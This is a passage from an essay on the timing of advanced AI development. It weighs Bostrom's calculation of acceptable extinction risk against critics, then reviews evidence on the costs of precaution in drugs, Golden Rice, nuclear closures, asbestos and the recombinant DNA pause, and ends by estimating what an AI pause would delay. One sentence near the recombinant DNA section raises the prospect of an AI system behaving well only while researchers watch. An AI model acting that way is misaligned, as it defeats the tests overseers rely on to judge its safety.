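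A vote might also lead to a later launch than Bostrom's averages do, even if people voted selfishly. Suppose the risk of a launch starts at 50 per cent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. If people weigh each year's gain in safety against their chance of dying that year, a healthy 30-year-old in a rich country would want to wait a little over 20 years, until the risk was about 5 or 6 per cent, even allowing for her rising chance of dying as she ages. Bostrom's average person would wait about nine years.

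Häggström also objects that the calculation counts years of good life and ignores most of what people want. He imagines asking ordinary people what chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects them to reject 95 per cent, 20 per cent and even 1 per cent. He offers no survey, so this is a guess, though probably a good one. A defender of the calculation could say that people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström calls that paternalism and does not support paternalism that risks killing everybody.

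Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the discussion. He argued that the surgery analogy gives the patient's wishes no place and has a utilitarian planner decide whether and when to operate. People want their children to be happy, he wrote, and they want the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse the person-affecting view on its own. He regards it as one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where rival moral theories each have delegates, and he thinks it worth working out what each caucus would want.

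On children, he answered that people also love their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch. In his paper he guesses that concern for children and concern for parents roughly cancel out. This is plausible for a family whose members are all alive, but it doesn't cover a couple who hope for grandchildren. On the person-affecting view, a grandchild who is never born loses nothing, and the model doesn't count the couple's disappointment.

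Another critic compared the paper to advice for someone who doesn't care whom he kills. Bostrom answered that governments are much closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible people equally. They spend far more on amenities for the living than on nuclear waste or climate change, and they leave large debts to their successors. The critic accepted this but replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. He suggested asking any elected politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He was confident that they would call it a catastrophe, and he is surely right. Bostrom describes governments accurately, but their behavior supports giving future people a small weight rather than none.

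The critic who had objected to the 97 per cent limit also imagined a machine that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people now have left. In the simplest model, this massacre is therefore equivalent to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the massacre to the gamble, since the survivors could have children. But nearly everyone would find the massacre monstrous, so they should find the gamble at least as bad.

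Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. The point about inequality is fair, but the first reply is weak, since a laboratory that launches a system it believes will probably kill everyone is doing more than allowing progress to continue. If the difference between acting and allowing matters, it also matters to his comparison of people killed by AI with people who die of old age.

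Häggström's harshest charge is that Bostrom has protected himself in advance, because he can answer any objection to his conclusion by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Exploring one view's implications is standard practice in philosophy, and the paper states its assumption early. But it also says, without that condition, that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette. Bostrom has said that he planned to include an analysis covering future generations but set it aside for later work that "might never get done". Häggström is entitled to complain about that choice, because policymakers can use only the analysis that Bostrom completed.

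### The waiting rule applied to humanity

The waiting rule uses a person's yearly chance of dying. Replacing that with humanity's yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI easily supplies part of the missing half.

Suppose the chance of such an extinction is 0.1 per cent a year. This is a reasonable assumption, since the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) for existential threats other than AI add up to about 9 per cent over the next century, or nearly 0.1 per cent a year. If research cuts the risk from AI by 10 per cent a year, waiting is then worthwhile until that risk falls to about 1 per cent, as Binder's model also implies.

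If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls continuously, the wait is ln(50/0.99)/0.1, or about 39 years. The table gives the same calculation for other hazards.

| Whose loss counts | Background hazard per year | Launch when the AI risk is | Wait from a start of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average person now alive, on Bostrom's figure | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Humanity, if other threats are severe | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
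| Humanity, on the middle assumption | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Humanity, if other threats are slight | 0.01% | 0.1% | 62 years |

The wait in the third row is thirty years longer than in the first. At the present rate of 62 million deaths a year, nearly 1.9 billion people would die in those years. The longer wait would lower the chance that the launch kills everyone by 19 percentage points, which for eight billion people is about 1.5 billion fewer expected deaths. So if every death counts the same, and AI would have prevented all the deaths during those years, the shorter wait is slightly better. However, most of the people who die during the wait would be old, and a failed launch would kill children too. Anyone who also places substantial value on the generations that extinction would prevent has a strong reason to wait the full 39 years.

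In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling other star systems loses the potential for at least a hundred trillion human lives. He still concluded that a utilitarian should put safety before speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years and a delay wastes only a tiny part of that time, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimated that cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

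By contrast, on the figures of his 2026 model, a year of research that cuts the risk from 20 to 18 per cent is barely worth waiting for. He treats a one-point cut in risk as worth a delay of ten million years in one calculation and about six months in the other, and nearly all of the difference comes from whom he counts. He had already noted in 2003 that, on a person-affecting view, extinction would take about 40 years from each living person. He thought this would be a great disaster, but one in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease.

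The figure of ten million years holds only if nothing else destroys humanity during the delay. If the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. So even people who care only about the far future should not wait indefinitely, and how long they should wait depends mainly on how dangerous the world is without AI.

Jonas's reason for protecting the future differs from the one in *Astronomical Waste*. He thinks human beings must continue to exist, but he doesn't aim for as many of them as possible. Someone who simply added up lives would accept a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of ending humanity and a 50 per cent chance of tripling the number of people who would ever live, but Jonas would refuse it. He might accept launching advanced AI once the risk had fallen to 1 per cent, provided that it really would remove the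 other threats to humanity. The purpose would then be to avert the greatest evil, as his exception requires, though he did write that humanity must "never" be the stake.

Most people probably care a lot about themselves and their families and somewhat about later generations. One reader of Bostrom's paper tried to model this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. On Bostrom's assumptions, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, this sacrifice justifies waiting about 22 years instead of nine, which cuts the risk at launch from 32 to about 16 per cent. Even a modest concern for the future would therefore halve the risk, though people who follow Jonas would still find 16 per cent appalling.

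### The value of waiting to learn

These calculations treat waiting as a way to make AI safer. Waiting can also help people learn how dangerous AI is. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open in order to learn more "option value".

Suppose a new technology does 10 units of good if it is safe and 100 units of harm if it is dangerous, with a 5 per cent chance that it is dangerous. Nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Adopting it now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analyst would adopt it. But suppose waiting a year would lose a tenth of the benefit and show whether the technology is dangerous. People would then adopt it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 9, or 8.55. They should wait, even though adopting now is better than never adopting. If they would learn nothing in that year, waiting is worth only about 3.55, and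 they should adopt it at once.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a more realistic version, with generative AI in mind. Each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that is improving faster. People may misuse the new technology and do great damage, and a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology is dangerous, but each year without a disaster makes it less likely that it is. If the technology starts with an even chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster each year, then after five years without a disaster the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 25 per cent.

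Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should usually adopt such a technology slowly at first and faster later, and that faster improvement can be a reason for slower adoption. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's power, a system that improves quickly could do more harm by the time anyone discovers the danger. Left to themselves, firms adopt too soon because they don't bear all the damage. In terms of incentives, this is Jonas's complaint about people who gamble with what belongs to others. A uniform tax or rule for all sectors helps but generally doesn't fully solve the problem, because potential losses are larger in some sectors than in others.

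The model suits harms that society would survive, such as fraud or sabotage, better than it suits extinction. Years without serious harm are evidence of safety only if a dangerous system would probably have caused trouble by then. If Yudkowsky is right that the danger begins when systems become more intelligent than people, years of harmless chatbots are very weak evidence about later systems. Deliberate tests on stronger systems could provide better evidence.

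Humanity can still launch later, but people who die during the wait lose that option and never get to use this information. That doesn't make the wait wrong, since most of them have children or friends who would be exposed to a reckless launch. But it gives a government that imposes a pause a reason to spend more on ordinary medicine while the pause lasts, and not to restrict the narrower AI systems that help doctors and chemists.

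## What caution and haste have cost with earlier technologies

Jonas and More both appeal to history. Jonas thinks people tend to see a technology's harm only when they can no longer stop it, and More thinks precaution would have denied earlier generations chlorinated water and X-rays. Several researchers have tried to measure such losses by looking for false alarms, where people acted against a danger that proved unreal, and missed warnings, where people failed to act against a real one. Some of the most harmful cautious decisions fit neither category, because the danger was real but the substitute was worse.

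### New drugs in the United States

Until 1962, an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug was safe, and could sell it unless the agency objected within 180 days. Congress changed the law that year, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. The new law also required proof that a drug worked, removed the time limit, and put clinical trials under the agency's supervision. The agency had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, so the best-known success of cautious drug regulation came before the reform.

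The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked what patients gained from the new rules. He modeled how drug launches from 1948 to 1962 related to the size of the market, and used the model to predict that companies would have launched about 41 new drugs a year under the old law. They had launched 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but launched only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, and Peltzman blamed the new rules for the whole drop. A rough check is to compare American companies with British ones. The American companies launched slightly more new drugs in 1960 and 1961, but about half as many by 1966–71.

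Having fewer new drugs does no harm if the missing ones would have been useless. Peltzman reasoned that buyers abandon a useless drug once they have some experience of it, so he compared the sales and prices of new drugs one year and four years after launch. For drugs launched before 1962, sales and prices had hardly fallen. He concluded that the law had prevented very little waste, while patients lost benefits worth $330 million to $400 million a year from the missing drugs, about the same as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

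Peltzman warned readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude. His model uses only fifteen years of data, and he attributes to market changes a fall in launches of new drugs from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. He also left drug safety out of the article. His weakest assumption is that doctors recognise a useless drug within four years. When the FDA had experts review drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, though doctors had prescribed many of them for years. Peltzman's conclusion may still hold for the new compounds he studied, since many of the failed products were combinations of older ones.

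Companies found the new system expensive. By 1976, developing a drug cost about $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to a 1985 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

From 1992, drug companies paid fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and two colleagues estimated in 2005 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe had led to the loss of at most 56,000. Even on the figures least favourable to speed, faster review saved two and a half times as many years of life as were lost. This comparison leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. The FDA also still demanded proof while reviewing drugs faster.

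The benefit of speed is greatest when people are dying in large numbers. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, credits the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits. The companies still completed large trials before approval.

### Golden Rice in India

Golden Rice is engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of going blind. Scientists had a prototype in 1999, but no country had approved the rice by the time *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated the losses from the delay.

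"The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition" (2014) assumes that Indian farmers could have started growing Golden Rice in 2002. It uses the pessimistic scenario from an earlier study, in which the rice would save about 204,000 years of healthy life annually, or 9 per cent of the healthy life India loses to vitamin A deficiency. On these assumptions, ten years of delay led to the loss of about two million years of healthy life, or 1.4 million after discounting later years by 3 per cent annually.

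Wesseler and Zilberman's other headline figure, $199 million a year, estimates how much harm the government must have feared for the delay to make sense, and so how heavily the objections must have weighed on officials. It is not a loss anyone suffered. In their model, officials expect to learn after about ten years whether the feared harm is real, and think it equally likely that it is or isn't. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the feared harm comes to at least $1.7 billion, about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. Spread over a decade, that is $199 million a year. The model also implies that opponents gain most by raising new doubts shortly before a decision, because officials who expect an answer soon have more reason to wait for it.

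The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the rice could have been ready in 2002. The first prototype had less than a twentieth of the beta-carotene in the best later lines. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders were still struggling to match the yields of ordinary rice, and Indian breeders reported the next year that plants carrying one version of the inserted genes grew stunted. Some of the delay was therefore due to ordinary plant breeding. In a 2016 reply to critics, Wesseler and Zilberman stood by their conclusion that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of years of healthy life. If the rice could have been ready only in 2008, the loss by 2012 would be about 800,000 years at the same yearly rate, which is still an enormous loss for the sake of avoiding a harm that nobody had demonstrated.

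### Closing nuclear reactors

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011, Japan stopped all its reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compares regions where prices rose by different amounts. Where they rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell and his colleagues estimated that the higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which have little more than a quarter of Japan's population. They compared this with about 1,230 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima, and concluded that closing the reactors had killed more people than the accident.

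The estimate could be somewhat too high, because the government was also urging people to save electricity, and some may have turned down the heating for that reason. The comparison itself is a more basic problem. Japan closed its reactors to prevent another accident, so the relevant number is the deaths a second accident would have caused, multiplied by its probability. Most of the deaths at Fukushima also came from a precaution, the evacuation.

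Germany's decision is easier to judge, because researchers have estimated the danger it removed. The government took eight older reactors offline for testing within days of the accident, and in May 2011 it decided never to restart them. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) studied the closure of ten of the country's seventeen reactors by 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, fuel prices, weather and power stations, and used it to predict how much each plant would have generated with and without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power, as Sunstein expected of a country that gave up nuclear energy.

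A 2020 working paper by Jarvis and his colleagues put the social cost of Germany's nuclear phaseout at $12 billion a year. Over 70 per cent of that was the value of lives shortened by air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* puts the toll at about 1,100 deaths a year. The version of the paper published in 2022 gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion, so the estimate depends on the method. The researchers calculated the deaths from the extra pollution and its usual effect on mortality, so nobody can identify the people who died. The closures may also have encouraged investment in wind and solar power, but emLab's *Out of phase*, a summary from the Californian research group behind the study, says the effects persisted through 2019 even after allowing for that.

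The accident record allows a rough estimate of how much the closures save. Before 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, and there had been three serious accidents including Fukushima, or one in nearly 5,000 reactor-years. Ten reactors running for a year would then have about a one-in-500 chance of an accident. If an accident cost €500 billion, closing them would save an average of €1 billion a year, a third of the lowest estimate of what the closures cost. Using €500 billion for every accident makes the closures look better, since the accident at Three Mile Island did little damage outside the plant. A German voter could still prefer the closures if she minds one large disaster more than the same number of deaths spread over many years. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of residents supported the policy.

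### Warnings that nobody acted on

The most widely used collection of missed warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which was followed by a second volume in 2013. The first volume covers fourteen hazards, beginning with radiation, whose first reported injuries date from 1896. According to its closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what the responsible authorities then did. The dates for three of the hazards are below.

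| Hazard | Credible warning | First controls | Ban or treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931 (Britain) | 1999 (Britain) |
| Lead in petrol | 1925 | 1970s (United States) | 1996 (United States) |
| Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | 1974 | 1978 (United States) | 1987 (Montreal Protocol) |

British factory inspectors warned about asbestos after noticing that the dust was injuring workers. By 1930 a government study had found scarred lungs in many who had worked with it for years. Britain then controlled the dust in some factories but went on using asbestos for almost seventy years. The European Environment Agency's chapter on asbestos puts the expected deaths in the European Union at 250,000 to 400,000 in the decades after its publication. It also cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 victims. In 1965 the link with a cancer of the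 lung's lining was plausible but unproven.

Lead in petrol, a subject of the European Environment Agency's second volume, fits Jonas's argument about momentum more closely. In 1924 several workers who made the additive in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. At an official conference the next year, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the public would be poisoned so slowly that nearly every car would use leaded petrol before people noticed. Refiners and carmakers spent the next fifty years building their products around it. After the United States began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, the average lead level in young children's blood fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre to under 3 by the early 1990s. Manufacturers also took lead out of food cans in those years, which explains part of the fall.

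In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that CFCs, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most sprays four years later, before anyone had observed the damage. Other uses kept growing until 1985, when British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on a treaty within two and a half years of that report.

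The two volumes can't show how often warnings prove true, because the editors chose cases that had ended badly. A reader in 1898 would have found the asbestos report among many other complaints about industrial dust, with no way to know which one historians would remember. The cases also include little about benefits. Asbestos protected people from fire, and CFCs replaced refrigerants that could poison or burn them. The second volume includes five stories in which people responded quickly and benefited, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk.

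The 2001 volume argues that prevention has visible, immediate costs for particular people, whereas the harms of inaction come later and are spread more widely. Critics of precaution argue nearly the opposite, that a ban's victims are the invisible ones. The evidence suggests that both are right about different losses. A manufacturer who must stop using asbestos knows exactly what he has lost and can lobby against the ban, but a German who dies from coal smoke is as anonymous as a worker who dies forty years after breathing in asbestos.

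### Counting false alarms

For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find out how often precaution goes wrong. They found 88 cases in which somebody had accused regulators of overreacting. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and scientists could later say with at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk did not exist.

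Hansen and Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and found that four were genuine. In one, the American government feared an epidemic of swine flu in 1976 and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, but several hundred of those vaccinated developed a paralysing illness, and about thirty of them died. The other three concerned the sweetener saccharin, the irradiation of food, and a disease of American maize. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real dangers, and scientists were still undecided about another third. The rest were mainly scares that regulators never acted on, or cases in which action against one risk had increased another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. They also suspect that some industries deliberately exaggerate the problem.

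Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the count for classifying risks as "real" on weak grounds, for instance by treating deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as proof of a cause. He argued that even a risk that doesn't exist could meet these criteria.

The test is also very hard to pass. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. If proof of safety is that rare, a false alarm may stay among the undecided cases for decades. The true number of false alarms among the 88 could therefore be anywhere from four to more than thirty. Because Hansen and Tickner started from accusations rather than a sample of regulations, four out of 88 measures how often the accusers were right and can't be used as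 an error rate for regulators.

Hansen and Tickner's category for trade-offs matters most for the dispute with Sunstein. A government that closes a reactor and burns coal has responded to a real danger, so its decision can't count as a false alarm, however many people the smoke kills. A sensible test that delays a drug by five years doesn't count either. Precaution can do most of its damage in cases that Hansen and Tickner exclude. Their count still refutes the common claim that most environmental scares turn out to be imaginary.

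James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and three colleagues used a better sample to answer a different question, whether Europe is more cautious than the United States. They listed almost 3,000 risks, picked 100 at random, and compared how strictly Europe and the United States had regulated each one in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average. They saw some sign that Europe had become relatively stricter since about 1990, but for most risks the ranking hadn't changed. Wiener and three co-editors reached a similar view from detailed cases in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), finding Europe more cautious about some hazards and the United States about others.

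The comparison of European and American regulation measured how strict the rules were, not whether they were wise. Its result still removes one popular argument against precaution, that Europe's slower growth shows what the precautionary principle costs. If Europe and the United States regulated risks about equally strictly on average, something else must explain the difference in growth.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

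The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on AI noted that society had paused other dangerous technologies before. The most famous example began in July 1974, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not already carry them. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Researchers mostly used a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg's group feared that an altered strain might escape and spread. They acknowledged that they were judging a potential risk and had no evidence of actual harm.

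As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mainly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could restart with safeguards matched to the danger. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The group advised against a few of the most dangerous experiments. The general pause lasted about seven months, though the American government did not issue its detailed rules until June 1976.

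The restrictions caused some delay after that. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at its universities for several months. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin had to work at a British military laboratory to comply with the rules. That year a rival group with the new company Genentech succeeded by using DNA its chemists had built, which was subject to looser rules. The FDA approved the insulin in 1982. No great industry was lost, and any delay from the pause was short compared with the years a new medicine usually takes to develop.

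Since no epidemic followed, some of the scientists decided that they had raised a false alarm. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. The lack of an epidemic did not settle the matter by itself, because the safeguards might have prevented one. Government researchers later tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria in a sealed laboratory and exposing mice to them. Almost none of the mice became infected. Officials relaxed the rules in stages from the late 1970s as such evidence accumulated.

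Jonas would not have expected scientists to stop work on a promising technology as early as they did with the DNA experiments, and Bostrom would worry that such a pause might never end. The pause that led to Asilomar is evidence against both, since scientists called it themselves and it ended. The German reactors support Bostrom, because a temporary shutdown for testing became permanent in about two months. The scientists who called the DNA pause wanted to resume their experiments and lost little by stopping. Most of them also depended on the same few public funders, who could enforce the rules by withholding grants. Germany's government answered to voters who mostly wanted the reactors gone. A pause in AI that governments impose on rival companies would lack the conditions that made the DNA pause easy to start and end.

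### Evidence without a total stake

None of these cases threatened to end humanity. The destruction of the ozone layer came closest, because it would have harmed the whole planet and taken generations to undo, but people would have survived it. Jonas's rule would therefore not have delayed a heart drug or closed a German reactor. It probably would not have stopped Golden Rice either, since changing a crop doesn't change human nature. The losses measured by Peltzman and by Wesseler and Zilberman are therefore evidence against strong precaution, but they don't show that Jonas's narrower rule would do too much harm.

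The history of asbestos does not support Jonas either. By 1931, an ordinary comparison of deaths with benefits would have justified much stricter controls, even without giving priority to the bad prognosis. The missed warnings are mostly cases of regulators ignoring evidence they already had.

For AI, the drug studies apply best to particular uses. A regulator who holds back a system that reads X-rays is in much the same position as the FDA with a new medicine, and should expect her statistics to leave out the patients who go without it. The studies are much less useful for deciding whether laboratories should build a system that might kill everyone. If a past technology had ended humanity, nobody would be left to record it, so the absence of such a case doesn't show that the danger is small.

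This history bears on Jonas's factual claim that large ventures allow no trial and error. CFCs were in effect tried out on the whole planet, and people corrected the error in time because the damage built up slowly and chemists knew from theory what to look for. With recombinant DNA, researchers could test the feared accident on mice in a sealed laboratory. The chance of an AI pause ending as the recombinant DNA pause did depends on whether anyone can design a comparable test for a system that might behave well only while researchers are watching.

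## What slower AI would postpone, and what the pauses of 2026 did

The studies of drugs, rice and reactors measured losses that had already happened. For advanced AI, most of the loss is a forecast, because nobody can count the patients whom an unbuilt system would have cured. A halt on training stronger models would not remove the benefits AI already provides, so people estimating the loss from a halt have to separate those benefits from the ones they hope for. They can also look at 2026, when leading AI companies paused parts of their own work.

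### Decades of biology in a few years

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known claim about the benefits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to the essay, calls this vision inspiring, but with reservations.

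Amodei reasoned that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that smarter researchers could have made many of them sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took about another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He guessed that AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. The five to ten years in his forecast begin only when "powerful AI" exists, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, so modest results before then don't refute him.

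Two years later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He added that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years afterwards. Yet he wrote the essay to argue that companies should improve their models more slowly. He has a commercial interest in people believing in the benefits, but his position is useful here because he accepts the main premise of the anti-progress objection, that delay can kill people, and still wants some delay.

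### What AI has delivered so far

The strongest evidence that AI benefits medicine comes from tasks such as reading scans, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The leading trial is MASAI, which covered more than 100,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned each woman's mammogram either to the usual two radiologists or to radiologists working with AI software. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sorted the images by risk, so that one radiologist read those at low or intermediate risk and two read those at high risk. It also helped the radiologists interpret the images.

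An expert panel summarises the results in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. With the software, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and did 44 per cent less reading, without recalling significantly more healthy women. Some cancers would never have made anyone ill, so finding more is not always a benefit. The researchers' main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which women discover between screenings. It was 12 per cent lower with the software, or about one fewer cancer for every 5,000 women screened. That difference could be due to chance, and the researchers had designed the trial only to show that the software was no worse. The software did detect a significantly larger share of the cancers present, but nobody has yet shown that it prevents deaths.

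Drug design is at an earlier stage. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a molecule, rentosertib, that blocks it. In 2025 Zuojun Xu, Feng Ren and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* a phase 2 trial that gave 71 patients in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. With about 18 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The trial mainly tested safety, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The result is promising, but many drugs that looked good at this stage have failed later.

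Some of the boldest scientific claims of 2026 are harder to assess. In September Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). *The New York Times* then asked how much of the credit belonged to Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the benefit of the AI is the time it saved those biologists, which may be worth much less than the discovery.

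In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematics is unusual because a machine can confirm a result within hours, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover.

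These results differ in how much they depend on further training of stronger models.

| Benefit | What produces it | Effect of a halt on training models stronger than today's |
|---|---|---|
| Better breast screening | Software that reads one kind of image | None |
| Rentosertib | Specialised models for biology and chemistry | None |
| The enzyme system | Claude, a general model, working with biologists | Little, since the model exists |
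| The mathematical manuscripts | A general model that OpenAI has trained but not released | Little, unless the halt also covers trained models |
| Cures for most major diseases | Systems that probably do not exist yet | Delay for at least as long as the halt, if no other method works |

A halt would therefore not affect the benefits for which there is good evidence, but it would postpone much larger, speculative ones. An opponent could object that a halt in 2023 would have looked equally harmless, and that it would have prevented the models behind the last two general results from existing. That objection is fair against a halt that lasts for years, because the list of things left unbuilt would keep growing.

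### What else patients wait for

Even a good idea for a drug takes years to help patients. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, calculated that from 2011 to 2020 drugs took 10.5 years on average to get from first human trial to approval, and that only 7.9 per cent of those that entered trials were approved. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule worth testing, and more than four years later it had published results from 71 patients. MASAI tested software that already existed, but it began recruiting in 2021 and did not report its main outcome until 2026.

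Manufacturing can also delay access to a drug. Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, was on the American government's shortage list from 2022 until February 2025, though its maker knew how to produce it. Adoption can be slow too. Doctors have had tablets that cure nearly everyone with hepatitis C since about 2014, but the World Health Organization estimated that by the end of 2022 only one infected person in five had received them. Better AI could have led to those tablets sooner, but it would not have paid for them or identified the people who didn't know they were infected.

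Amodei's 2024 essay offers a partial answer, arguing that trials are slow largely because researchers are trying to measure small effects. A drug that works extremely well needs fewer patients and gets through trials faster, as the COVID vaccines did in under a year. This is right about many diseases but less convincing about ageing, which matters most to Bostrom's calculation of the losses from delay. Nobody can show in nine months that a treatment adds decades to people's lives, although researchers might come to trust a blood test as a substitute for waiting.

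A pause in AI could harm patients significantly even though trials take up most of the time needed to develop a drug. Suppose a team looking for a drug needs four years of laboratory work with today's models, and the next generation of models would cut this to one year. Trials and approval then take 10.5 years in either case.

- Without a pause, patients get the drug after 1 + 10.5 = 11.5 years.
- With a one-year pause in training, the team works with today's models for a year and gets a quarter of the way. The new models then do the remaining three-quarters in nine months. Patients get the drug after 1 + 0.75 + 10.5 = 12.25 years.

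The pause delays the drug's benefits by nine months. If the drug would save 10,000 lives a year, 7,500 people die who would have lived. The length of the trials cancels out, so the number of deaths would be the same if they took two years or twenty.

If new models make the laboratory work on a drug s times as fast, a one-year pause delays the drug by 1 − 1/s years. If they cut the work from four years to three, the delay is three months. If nobody could find the drug without the new models, the delay is the full twelve months. It can't be longer than that unless the pause also damages research after it ends, for instance because the team breaks up.

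Long trials do change who loses from a pause. In the example, the pause harms nobody who dies in the next eleven years, since the drug would have come too late for them anyway. It harms people who fall ill later, some of whom are now healthy. Bostrom's simplest models assume that everyone benefits as soon as advanced AI succeeds, so they count the deaths of people who are already old and sick among the harms of delay, even though many of these people would die during the trials with or without a pause.

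The loss from delaying AI is also smaller if trials are full. Hospitals have a limited number of suitable patients, so if existing methods already supply more drug candidates than doctors can test, extra ones of the same quality would only join the queue. AI would then help mainly by picking better candidates. About eight of every 100 drugs entering trials are approved. If stronger models doubled that to 16, a year without them would mean eight fewer approvals for every 100 drugs entering trials, or six months of output at the new rate.

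This suggests that a one-year pause would delay medical progress, probably by months, and that most of the effect would come more than a decade later. Each further year of pause would add at least as much delay. A thirty-year halt could postpone by thirty years any discoveries that only stronger AI could make.

### What the companies stopped

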